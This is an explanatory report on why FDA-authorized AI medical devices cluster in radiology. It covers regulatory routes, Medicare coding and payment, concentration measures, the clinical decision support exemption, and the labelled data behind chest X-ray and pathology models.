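# How data and payment decide where AI is deployed and overseen first

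## What it means for medical AI to be cleared, paid for and used

AI-enabled medical devices are products that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help diagnose, monitor or treat illness. Some are stand-alone programs, such as software that marks a suspected fracture on an X-ray. Others are built into larger machines, like functions that remove noise from a scanner's images. To sell these products in the United States, companies generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized since 1995.

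Most entries on the list fall under radiology, the specialty that reads X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 entries up to June 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology. Pathology, which diagnoses disease from tissue and cells, had ten, obstetrics and gynecology had five, and ear, nose and throat medicine had one.

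AI arrived in radiology far ahead of the rest of medicine. If data and money steered it there, they may also steer much more capable AI towards some kinds of work before others, whether or not anyone there can supervise it. Judging this requires knowing what an entry on the FDA's list means, which is that a company has permission to sell the product. Before the product reaches patients, it still needs a billing code, an insurer's decision to cover the service, a price, a buyer and a change in somebody's daily routine, and it can fail at any of these steps.

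### How a model learns to read an X-ray

A small company that wants to sell software that checks emergency department X-rays and draws a box around any suspected wrist fracture might collect 50,000 wrist X-rays and pay radiologists to label each one "fracture" or "no fracture". The model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the brightness of the pixels into a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are meaningless. A training program compares each score with the label, calculates the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Nobody writes a rule for what a fracture looks like. This is supervised learning, the usual approach for such a task and one kind of machine learning. *Paying for software technologies in Medicare*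 (2024), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, applies the term "machine learning" to any algorithm that learns from data without explicit programming.

A model with that many parameters can memorize its examples, so a high score on the training X-rays is little evidence that it will work on new ones. The company therefore tests it on X-rays not used in training, ideally from other hospitals with other machines, and compares its answers with a reference standard, such as the majority verdict of three radiologists. Suppose the test set has 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with fractures. If the tool flags 90 of the 100 fractures, its sensitivity is 90%. If it also flags 45 of the 900 healthy wrists, it correctly leaves the other 855 unflagged, so its specificity is 95%.

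The tool's usefulness depends on how common fractures are where it is used, as well as on those two figures. In the test set, two flags in three are right (90 of 135). In a clinic where only 2 X-rays in 100 show a fracture, the same software will flag 18 real fractures and 49 healthy wrists in every 1,000 X-rays, so nearly three flags in four will be false.

Generative AI, such as chatbots, produces text or images of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign that the FDA had authorized a generative AI device by June 2026.

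### The FDA's three routes

The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress has excluded several kinds of software from that definition, as the Congressional Research Service explains: administrative software, general wellness apps, electronic patient records, and some programs that advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. The wrist tool analyzes a patient's image to diagnose an injury, so it is a device.

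The FDA then sorts devices by risk. Class I includes bandages, Class II includes CT scanners and infusion pumps, and Class III includes pacemakers and other products whose failure could kill. Most AI-enabled devices are in Class II. The company must take one of three routes, depending on the device's class and whether a similar product is already on sale.

The most common route is the 510(k). The company picks a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market, and argues that its own product is "substantially equivalent", or as safe and effective. According to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*, the submission should compare the two devices on points such as intended use, target population, anatomical site, design and performance. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference does not harm safety or effectiveness. It can use laboratory tests, animal studies, published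 literature or clinical trials, but the FDA does not need clinical data for most 510(k) devices. The average submission is about 35 pages long. For the wrist tool, a test on stored X-rays like the one above might well be enough, and the company would not have to show that the tool improved any patient's recovery.

Getting a device to market is harder when no predicate exists. The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and the company has to justify the device on its own merits. Under the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the evidence must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and its probable benefits must outweigh its probable risks. The company submits laboratory data and, where relevant, clinical data, and proposes "special controls", which are rules for that type of device, such as a performance standard. If the FDA declines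 the request, the device stays in Class III and the company may not sell it. If the FDA grants it, the agency creates a new category, and later companies can use the device as their predicate.

That last feature makes a great difference to later developers. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that detects wrist fractures, and by Alshahrani's count nine 510(k) clearances have followed in the same category. The imagined company can therefore take the shorter route because another developer has already taken the longer one. Another De Novo grant from 2018, for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery in the brain, has had 85 successors. Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, points out that developers can search the FDA's list for a predicate, and that if they find none, they probably need a De Novo request.

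Premarket approval, the third route, applies to Class III devices and is the strictest. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* requires laboratory studies and clinical investigations, with study protocols, results for individual patients and a record of complications. Proof of effectiveness must rest mainly on well-controlled investigations, which the FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* describes as having a stated objective, a way of choosing and assigning patients that limits bias, and a comparison with a control, such as a placebo, an established treatment or the known course of the disease. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not count.

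In Alshahrani's data, 96.2% of entries came through the 510(k) route, 2.5% through De Novo and 1.3% through premarket approval. Alshahrani cautions against reading this in itself as a sign of weak oversight, since 510(k) is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of all kinds. But for nearly all the AI on the list, authorization means the FDA has accepted that the product is similar enough to an earlier one, which is not independent evidence that patients benefit.

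### From permission to routine use

If the wrist tool gets 510(k) clearance, the company may sell it and hospitals may use it, but insurers still have no way to identify the service on a bill. American doctors and hospitals claim payment under standard codes, most of them from the Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The AMA issues temporary Category III codes for new technology and collects evidence on use and results before a service can get a permanent Category I code. The AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* warns that a code guarantees neither coverage nor payment.

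The payer, meaning whoever pays for the care, decides whether to cover a tool. The largest single payer is Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS's *Medicare Coverage of Items and Services* sets out three conditions: the service must fall within a benefit category named in law, the law must not exclude it, and it must be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosis or treatment. Regional contractors make most of these decisions, claim by claim where no general policy exists. The same wrist tool, with the same evidence, could therefore be covered in one region but not in the next.

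Even a covered service may bring a hospital no extra money, because Medicare often includes the cost of one item in its payment for another. According to MedPAC, Medicare's payment system for outpatient hospital care recognized EyeBox, a device that tracks eye movements to help diagnose concussion, in 2020. But until 2023, Medicare included the device in the payment for whatever else the patient received on the same visit. After that, hospitals received a separate payment, which was $122 in 2024. If Medicare treated the wrist tool as part of the X-ray, the hospital would receive no extra money for using it but would still have to pay the company.

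A hospital may buy a tool even if it gets no separate payment for using it. Many hospitals have a value analysis committee, which reviews each device before the hospital puts it to use, according to AAPC's *Tech & Innovation in Healthcare*. The committee might decide that missing fewer fractures at night, when no radiologist is in the building, is worth the fee. Something similar already happens with software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy. The FDA has authorized several such systems, but Medicare has no general payment specific to them, and *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* reports that hospitals generally absorb the cost. A tool can therefore come into use without separate payment if the buyer wants it enough, and CMS's *Getting Started* notes that decisions on coding, coverage and payment need not come in any particular order.

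The last step, use, is the easiest to overlook. The FDA can clear the wrist tool, Medicare can pay for it and a hospital can install it without any patient's care changing. Its flags may reach the screen two minutes after the emergency doctor has read the X-ray and sent the patient for a cast. Or false alarms may pile up, as they did in the clinic with few fractures, until the staff stop opening the results.

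The limited evidence on actual use suggests that this gap is wide. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of about 16 million commercially insured American adults for AI services that have their own billing codes. They found 14,133 uses, on 8,272 patients, between 2018 and 2023. Three quarters of the uses were of a single service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Yearly use grew roughly twentyfold over the period. Claims data cover only what is billed, so they miss AI built into scanners and tools that hospitals pay for out of their own budgets, and the true figure is higher by an unknown amount. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* cites studies that found less use of AI in rural hospitals, in hospitals without a teaching role and in lower-income areas.

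### Deployment and oversight

Here, an AI is deployed when its outputs affect decisions in ordinary work. Authorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The wrist tool is authorized and installed but not deployed, because its flags go unread. A hospital that runs the tool silently for a month to compare its answers with the radiologists' has not deployed it either. But a doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a patient and acts on the answer has deployed an AI for a medical purpose, even though the FDA never reviewed it for that.

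Assistive AI informs a professional who makes the decision, as the wrist tool does. Autonomous AI gives a result that no professional reviews first. The AMA's classification of AI services has a middle category, "augmentative", for software that analyzes or measures something and leaves the interpretation to a clinician. According to MedPAC, both assistive and augmentative services still need a clinician's interpretation and report, so both count as assistive here. Developers are becoming more interested in autonomous AI. Shumaker's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*, a law firm's note to its clients, reports that the AMA started work on codes for services that depend entirely on an algorithm because it was receiving more applications for them.

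Oversight means the arrangements that let people find out when a deployed AI is making errors and correct or stop it. The FDA's review before sale is one part of this, but Congressional Research Service analysts point out that the agency's system evaluates a device at a single point in time. Suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the wrist tool begins to miss fractures in children. An emergency doctor may see one of those children again a week later, find and treat the fracture, and never learn that the software had passed the first image as normal. Oversight readiness is the ability to detect such an error, trace it to the AI, and report it to someone with the authority to act.

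Four explanations for radiology's lead recur below. More than one may be true, because a tool can stall before it reaches the FDA for lack of data, or long afterwards for lack of a price. Radiology may have had far more labelled data, because its departments already stored digital images alongside written reports. Its answers may be easier to check, so developers, regulators and buyers can all tell whether a tool works. Companies may have moved into imaging because a hospital or an insurer was willing to pay for the tools. Or radiologists may have had more to gain from these tools, or less power to refuse them, than other doctors did.

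## How concentrated cleared AI is, and what the count leaves out

All four explanations assume that radiology's lead is real. Some of that lead could instead come from how the FDA counts devices and sorts them into specialties, so the count needs checking first.

Alshahrani copied the whole list from the FDA's website on October 15, 2026, and sorted its 1,614 entries by review panel, the FDA's administrative label for a device's specialty. Radiology had 1,230 entries (76.2%), cardiovascular 154 (9.5%) and neurology 73 (4.5%). Fifteen other panels shared the remaining 157, none with more than 30. Pathology had ten, fewer than the 35 from a single company, Aidoc, which sells software that flags urgent findings on scans.

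### Measuring the concentration

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, summarized the imbalance with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. To calculate it, take each panel's share of the list as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares. If one panel had every entry, the index would be 1. If all 18 panels had equal shares, it would be 1/18, or about 0.06. Alshahrani's figures for the whole list give:

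0.762² + 0.095² + 0.045² + the squares of fifteen small shares ≈ 0.581 + 0.009 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.593

The list is more concentrated than one split evenly between two panels, which would score 0.5. The index squares each panel's share, which gives large shares extra weight, and radiology alone accounts for 98% of the total. The index is therefore close to the square of radiology's share, and growth in a small specialty hardly changes it.

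The table shows Alshahrani's counts for four periods beside the index that Lee and Youn calculated for almost the same periods. Their last period ends in December 2025.

| Period | Entries | Entries per year | Radiology's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 2 | 35.7% | 0.181 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 48 | 62.1% | 0.427 |
| 2020–2022 | 405 | 135 | 85.7% | 0.738 |
| 2023–June 2026 | 977 | 279 | 76.8% | 0.612 |

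In its first two decades the list was short and mixed, with many laboratory devices from hematology and toxicology. Radiology came to dominate it after 2016, when companies began to use deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered models and works well on images.

Researchers disagree about what has happened since. Lee and Youn call the drop after 2022 the first statistically significant fall in radiology's share on record. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted the same number of entries, 1,430 up to the end of 2025, but describe the share as stable. The disagreement is mostly about the baseline. Radiology's recent share is clearly lower than in 2020–2022, but Alshahrani pooled all the entries from before 2023 and got 75.4%, slightly less than the share since. This suggests that 2020 to 2022 were the unusual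 years and that the share to explain is about three quarters. The number of radiology entries is also still growing quickly, with 254 added in 2025.

The growth outside radiology is narrow. Between 2020–2022 and the latest period, neurology went from 6 entries to 53, mostly systems that guide surgeons or their robots and software that analyzes brain waves and sleep. Gastroenterology and urology went from 4 to 22, of which 16 were polyp detectors for colonoscopy. Anesthesiology went from 3 to 22, half of them home tests for sleep apnea. Most of these products work on images or on electrical and other signals from the body, much as radiology's do, and few work on what a patient says or a doctor writes down.

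### Entries, scanners and panels

Each entry on the list is one authorization, so if the company behind the wrist tool improves its software and gets a second clearance, the FDA adds a second entry. Aidoc's 35 entries cover only six product names, because the company has mostly sought separate clearances for different findings. Alshahrani merged entries that shared a manufacturer and a product name, ignoring version numbers, and was left with 1,195 devices, of which 878 (73.5%) were in radiology. Matching by name is approximate, but the repeated entries seem to inflate radiology's share by only about three percentage points.

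A quarter of the list, 399 entries, is imaging equipment such as CT, MRI and ultrasound machines, and seven large manufacturers hold 72% of those entries. The AI in these machines typically removes noise from the image, positions the patient or chooses the scan settings, rather than making a diagnosis. A hospital may acquire it just by replacing an old CT scanner, without having looked for AI, so these entries are poor evidence of where AI has taken on medical judgment.

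Radiology is still far ahead without the 399 scanner entries. Even if all of them fall under the radiology panel, radiology keeps 831 of the other 1,215 entries, or 68%. Without the repeated entries as well, it has at least 608 of 925 devices, or 66%. Its share still peaks in 2020–2022. Without scanners, it would be at least 56%, 80% and 69% in the three periods since 2016.

The panels are a rougher guide. Software that alerts stroke teams to a blocked artery counts as radiology because it analyzes a CT scan, but Lee and Youn point out that the people who act on the alert may be emergency doctors or neurologists. If all 86 entries in the FDA's category for triage and notification software moved to other specialties, radiology's share of the list would drop to 71%. Similarly, a home sleep apnea test is in the anesthesiology panel, though the patient never sees an anesthesiologist. Golshani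 and Joseph found no entries under a psychiatric panel, and they warn that some behavioral-health tools may be under other headings.

How much this matters depends on the explanation being tested. The radiology panel is a reasonable label for explanations based on labelled data and checkable answers, because those are properties of the scan, whoever reads the result. It's a bad label for explanations based on professional incentives, because a radiologist and an emergency doctor may feel differently about software that reads a scan before a radiologist does, and the list doesn't record which of them uses it.

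The FDA's list also omits some devices the agency has authorized. According to the web page that carries the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorized devices, and the list is not comprehensive. A device whose summary never mentions AI could be left off. The count for a past year can also rise, because the FDA adds devices after it has published their summaries. Lee and Youn counted 331 authorizations for 2025 in a copy from March 2026, and Alshahrani counted 335 in October. Nobody has measured whether the omissions are more common in one specialty than in others.

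### Software that never needs permission

Some software is missing from the count because Congress excluded it from the definition of a medical device. For programs that advise clinicians, the exclusion comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of that law. This guidance, dated January 29, replaced a version published three weeks earlier. It is not binding, but companies use it to judge whether the agency is likely to take enforcement action against them.

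A program escapes the definition only if it meets all four of the law's conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from an instrument that takes measurements from the body.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published treatment guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients remains a device.
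- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The condition about images and signals keeps nearly all of radiology's diagnostic AI under FDA regulation. It also applies beyond radiology because the FDA counts pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, and it counts any other picture as one if software analyzes it for a medical purpose, even if the picture was taken for another reason. The condition covers patterns too, such as an electrocardiogram or a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, but not a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, which is only medical information.

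Suppose the wrist company develops a second product that reads the radiologist's finished report but not the X-ray. It compares the report with treatment guidelines and gives the doctor a list of options with the reasoning behind each one. If the doctor has time to check that reasoning, the product could meet all four conditions, and the company could sell it without a submission to the FDA. If the company then adds a feature that measures the fracture on the X-ray, that feature is a device.

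Programs for critical, time-sensitive tasks fail the last condition because the FDA considers a professional facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. In one of the guidance's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test is of little concern to the FDA, but it becomes a focus of oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

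The FDA has recently loosened its position on software that gives a single answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that critics of the agency's 2022 guidance included the chairman of the Senate's health committee, who argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. The agency still holds that a program that gives a doctor one specific diagnosis or treatment is directing the doctor, so it remains a device in law. But the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. The Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent approach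 to such products as somewhat deregulatory.

A company that sells software for reading X-rays has to go through the FDA, while a company that sells software for choosing antibiotics may not, so the list probably overstates radiology's share of all medical AI. We don't know by how much, because companies that don't need permission don't file anything that could be counted. There are also no filings to count for the general-purpose chatbots that some doctors consult.

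The exemption can't explain every gap. Pathology and dermatology depend on images, and much of cardiology depends on electrocardiograms, so software for those fields also normally needs FDA review. Pathology's ten entries therefore reflect real scarcity. The exemption is more likely to leave AI out of the count in fields that work from histories, notes and laboratory results, such as internal medicine.

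### Predicates and manufacturers

After all these corrections, radiology still has around two thirds of authorized AI devices. Researchers who study the list have suggested two reasons that lie partly outside data and payment: radiology had more predicates, and companies that already made scanners added AI to them.

The case for predicates rests on how often later companies have reused the categories that De Novo grants created. Alshahrani counted 40 such grants on the list. The FDA has since cleared 181 more devices in 22 of those categories. Of these devices, 85 are in the stroke-alert category and came from 27 groups of manufacturers. That category covers software that flags many kinds of urgent finding, and companies are still using it. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the Australian company Harrison-AI submitted a triage product called Annalise Enterprise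 in this category on November 28, 2025, and the FDA cleared it 95 days later, on March 3, 2026.

Companies outside radiology more often have to take the harder routes, De Novo or premarket approval. Only 1.5% of radiology entries came through these routes, against 11.2% of all other entries and six out of ten in pathology. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a median review time of 134 days for a 510(k) and 264 days for a De Novo request among 952 entries up to November 2024. The median was 127 days in radiology and 260 in pathology, though pathology then had only eight entries. Companies also have to pay for the extra evidence a De Novo request needs.

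But predicates seem to speed up an advance already under way more than they explain where it begins. The stroke-alert and wrist-fracture categories opened in the same year, both cover software that analyzes medical images, and any competitor could enter either one. Yet companies have won more than nine times as many clearances in the stroke-alert category. Predicates can't account for that difference, since both categories had one. The breadth of the stroke-alert (triage) category probably accounts for some of it, and hospitals may also have been more willing to pay for faster stroke care.

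A specialty can also acquire a predicate fairly quickly if a company wants one. Gastroenterology had almost no AI devices before 2021, when the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that detects polyps during colonoscopy, and 19 clearances have followed in that category. The 181 follow-on clearances are only 11.7% of the 510(k) clearances on the list. Most of the rest belong to older or broader categories, such as image-processing software and scanners, and Alshahrani cites earlier work by Muehlematter and colleagues that traced many AI devices back to predicates that contained no AI. Radiology's real advantage may be that it had been buying regulated software and machines for decades before deep learning arrived.

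Having a predicate doesn't exempt a device from review. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition to exempt some radiology AI from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* lists the four types of device the petition covered, including triage software. The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

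The scanner makers' part is easier to measure. Lee and Youn sorted 576 manufacturers into types. Large incumbents had more than 1,000 employees and dated from before 2000, while start-ups were founded in 2010 or later and had not yet gone public. Radiology accounted for 358 of the incumbents' 385 entries (93.0%) and 666 of the start-ups' 928 (71.8%). Lee and Youn interpret this to mean that established equipment makers use AI to make their own machines more attractive, while start-ups have no machines to protect and can look for work in other specialties.

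Lee and Youn express the difference between incumbents and start-ups as an odds ratio. Incumbents had 27 entries outside radiology and 358 inside it, odds of about 0.075. Start-ups had 262 outside and 666 inside, odds of about 0.39, which is roughly five times as high. After adjusting for the period in which the FDA authorized each device, the ratio was 5.09. Many companies have several entries, which aren't independent of one another, and allowing for this gave a plausible range of 2.04 to 12.71. The difference looks real, but its size is uncertain. Lee and Youn also classified most of the smaller companies by founding year and name alone.

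Despite the odds ratio of five, more than seven in ten start-up entries are in radiology, and start-ups account for 61% of all the radiology entries that Lee and Youn counted. Without the incumbents, radiology's share of the list falls only from 76.5% to 70.4%. Hundreds of young companies with no scanners to sell chose radiology, so protecting a hardware business can't have been their reason.

None of these studies tests causes. Golshani and Joseph say so directly, Lee and Youn call their explanations plausible rather than demonstrated, and Alshahrani notes that the list can't show why any specialty grew. The list has six administrative fields, such as the date, the company and the panel, and includes only products the FDA authorized. A specialty may have few entries because the FDA turned companies down, because companies built products that needed no permission, or because they never had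 enough labelled examples to train a model.

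## Labelled data: why imaging had it and other specialties did not

The usual explanation for radiology's lead is that it had the data, which can mean four things. The information must exist in a lasting form, such as an X-ray film or a glass slide. It must be digital so that a computer can process it. Files from different hospitals and machines must share a format, or developers have to convert them before training a model. Each example also needs a label, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". Old X-ray films in a basement meet only the first condition, and unsorted skin photographs on a hard disk meet the first two.

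### Film, files and reports

For most of the twentieth century radiologists read X-rays from film, so hospitals already had a lasting image to file. In the 2000s they moved to picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store scans as files and send them to any screen in the building. The share of American hospitals with PACS rose from 8.5% in 2000 to 76% in 2008, according to Bassett's *Whitepaper*, a news report on a study by the Dorenfest Institute. The rest of the hospital moved to digital records more slowly. In a 2009 survey described in AuntMinnie's *Report 2 of US hospitals meet meaningful use criteria*, 83% of hospitals had an image archive, while adoption of electronic patient records had grown by only 3.2% in a year.

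The common format is older than most of the archives. In the early 1980s the American College of Radiology and a trade association of electrical manufacturers began work on a shared way to store and exchange medical images. They presented Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM) in 1993, according to *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard*. A DICOM file holds the image and details such as who the patient is and how the machine took it. With this format, the wrist company described earlier could collect X-rays from three hospitals with three brands of machine and read them all with one program.

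Imaging labels were a by-product of ordinary work. A radiologist writes a report on each scan for the doctor who ordered it, and the hospital keeps the report with the image. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) explain in *ChestX-ray8* that researchers had labelled collections of everyday photographs by paying members of the public to describe them online, but that people without medical training can't label a chest X-ray. Wang and Peng's team instead wrote software to extract the labels from the reports.

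### One public dataset and its mistakes

Wang and colleagues at the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health searched its archive for eight findings, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They collected 108,948 frontal chest X-rays of 32,717 patients, taken between 1992 and 2015.

Two existing text-analysis programs found disease names in each report and matched synonyms to a single term. Negation was harder to handle because radiologists spend much of a report listing what they did not see. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple rule might mark only the first disease as absent. The team wrote rules that followed the sentence's grammar, so that "clear of" applied to all three. The software labelled an image normal if no disease remained, as happened for 77% of the collection.

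The team tested the software on reports from another collection that people had annotated by hand. Nine in ten of the labels it assigned matched the human annotation (a precision of 0.90), and it found 91% of the labels that the annotators had given. This test measured how well the software reads reports, but did not compare any label with an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner (2019) made that comparison in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. By then the collection was called ChestX-ray14 and had grown to 112,120 images and 14 findings. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, re-read about 700 images, 50 for each label, and judged the labels by two rules. The lenient rule accepted a label if the image could plausibly support it, and the strict rule was closer to normal clinical practice. The table gives the share of labels that were right.

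| Label | Judged against reports | Judged against X-rays, lenient rule | Judged against X-rays, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% | 10% |

Emphysema did worst because the word has two meanings. It usually means a lung disease, but in 86% of these images it meant air trapped under the skin. The labels for a collapsed lung looked better, at 90%, but four in five of those images showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A model trained on them could score well by learning to recognize the tube.

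Better text software would fix the emphysema mistake but not the difference between the reports and the images, which Oakden-Rayner traces to how radiologists write. They leave out what the other doctor already knows, and a whole report may say only that nothing has changed since the last scan. About a quarter of the images labelled normal did show something, even by the lenient rule.

Later collections have similar problems. *CheXpert* (2019) has 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, labelled for 14 observations. Its labelling software could mark a finding as uncertain. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection labelled by the same software. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection. In one case,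 the software recorded pneumonia although the report described nothing "to suggest pneumonia".

That figure probably exaggerates the error rate in the full collections. Rafferty and Rajan took equal numbers of images from six categories, so difficult findings like pneumonia counted for more than they do in practice. The two radiologists also disagreed on about one image in five, so some of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of reading chest X-rays.

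Labels this poor were still good enough to train on. Random errors partly cancel out over 100,000 examples, but the model learns a consistent error like the emphysema one. Free data also attracted people who had no hospital of their own. Oakden-Rayner notes that 346 teams registered for a pneumonia detection competition that reused the NIH images with new labels made by radiologists.

### Pathology has the answers but not the files

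Pathology has very few authorized AI devices, even though its diagnoses are among the best labels in medicine and often confirm or rule out what a radiologist only suspected. Laboratories keep the glass slides, and pathologists write a report on each case, but most practices do not have the slides as image files.

The College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 378 practice leaders, 26% of whom said their practice digitizes slides. Only 15% of practices use digital slides for primary diagnosis. The College's *In case you missed it CAP releases 2024 practice characteristics survey* reports that 28% digitized slides in 2024, up from 20% in 2022. The small drop since 2024 may be due to differences in who answered, but there is no sign of the rapid switch that radiology made in the 2000s.

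Part of the reason is that digital X-rays replaced film, while scanning slides adds a step to the laboratory's work. A technician must still cut the tissue, stain it and mount it on glass. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026) puts a typical scanned slide at 1 to 2 gigabytes, so a laboratory that makes 1,000 slides a day would have to store 1 to 2 terabytes daily. The paper also notes that the FDA first authorized a system for making primary diagnoses from digital slides in 2017. In CAP TODAY's *Digital pathology leaders on momentum and AI* (2025), an executive at Roche, which sells such systems, said that reimbursement was still a problem.

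Pathology's slide files are also less uniform than radiology's. *The Iris File Extension* reports that DICOM, a standard designed for radiology, added support for slides in 2010 but was adapted little to suit them. Most slide scanners still save files in their makers' own formats, according to *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*. Pathologists also disagree about whether DICOM suits their field. *The path forward*, an editorial in a pathology journal, describes a debate in which one side called the standard too monolithic for modern software and the other pointed to hospitals that already use it successfully.

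These obstacles can be overcome. KLAS's *Digital Pathology 2026*, a market research report, describes France and the Netherlands as well ahead of the United States and attributes their lead to centralized health systems, broader regulatory clearances and an earlier start.

The lack of scanners holds back AI in pathology in two ways. Developers have fewer digital slides to train on, and they have few customers, because a practice that reads slides through a microscope has no images to give the software. The shortage of customers now looks like the bigger problem. A few large institutions have digital archives big enough to train on, and *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a pathology model called Prov-GigaPath had the best results on 25 of 26 benchmark tasks. But most American practices couldn't run such a model on their daily cases.

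### Dermatology often has no image at all

Dermatology has no routine equivalent of the frontal chest X-ray. A dermatologist can examine a mole, decide it is harmless and record that in the patient's notes without taking a photograph. Dermatologists who do take one may use a phone or a dermatoscope, a magnifier held against the skin, and the lighting, distance and angle vary.

Labels are also scarce because the firmest answer comes from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of the tissue, and doctors biopsy mainly the lesions that worry them. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 moles, biopsies 50 and finds 10 melanomas. One in five of the biopsied moles is a melanoma, compared with about one in 100 of all the moles that patients bring in. The other 950 moles, which a screening tool most needs to recognize as harmless, are labelled only by the doctor's opinion. More photographs alone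 wouldn't solve this, and if a developer paid dermatologists to label them, those labels would still be opinions.

### Did the data cause the lead?

Golshani and Joseph list large, labelled, standardized collections of images among the plausible reasons for radiology's share of the FDA's list. Lee and Youn think better data outside imaging may be helping other specialties grow. Neither study measured the data. A direct test would be to estimate how many digital, labelled examinations each specialty had in, say, 2015, and compare that with its later authorizations.

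Three quarters of hospitals had digital archives by 2008, but AI devices became numerous only after 2016, so investment in AI can't have produced the archives. Hospitals bought them to store and share scans.

Government payment policy came too late to be the origin of digital image archives, which most hospitals had long before Medicare cut its payments for film. CMS's *Payment Reduction for X-Rays Taken Using Film* (2016) implemented a law that cut the technical part of Medicare's fee for film X-rays by 20% from January 2017. AuntMinnie's *Medicare to cut analog x-ray payments starting in 2017* describes smaller cuts of 7% from 2018 and 10% after 2022 for an older digital method that uses cassettes. These rules pushed the last users of film to switch.

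But the same purchases also gave radiology departments networks, reading screens and suppliers who could add a new program to a system already in use. These would have made AI easier to sell even if the images had been useless for training. Because the data and infrastructure arrived together, the FDA's list can't be used to separate their effects.

If the wrist company pays a radiologist $250 an hour and each X-ray takes a minute, labelling 50,000 X-rays takes about 830 hours and costs about $210,000, or about $625,000 with three readers per image. A well-funded start-up can afford that, so free labels from reports helped but probably were not decisive. A company starting with 50,000 glass slides would first need scanners, technicians and 50 to 100 terabytes of storage. Of the four conditions, having the images in digital form seems to matter most, because a company that has the files can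 pay to have them labelled.

The availability of data also explains little about companies' choices within radiology. Ordinary X-rays are far more common than the CT scans that reveal a blocked artery in the brain. Yet companies have won many more clearances for stroke alerts than for wrist-fracture detection, although stroke alerts are a broader category.

### Models that need fewer labels

The argument that labels are the bottleneck applies to supervised learning. Much recent work instead starts with a foundation model, which learns general features from a large unlabelled collection before a developer adapts it to a particular task. One method trains the model to fill in hidden patches of an image, so the hidden patches serve as the labels. Another trains it to match each X-ray with its own report.

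A model trained in the second way can look for a disease that nobody labelled. To look for pneumonia, for example, it scores whether an X-ray better fits a sentence saying that pneumonia is present or one saying that it is absent. CheXzero, a model from 2022, learned from hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays and their reports. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* reports that it scored about 0.95 on several findings, measured by area under the curve on X-rays from outside its training collection. This means that, given one X-ray with the finding and one without, the model scores the first higher about 95% of the time.

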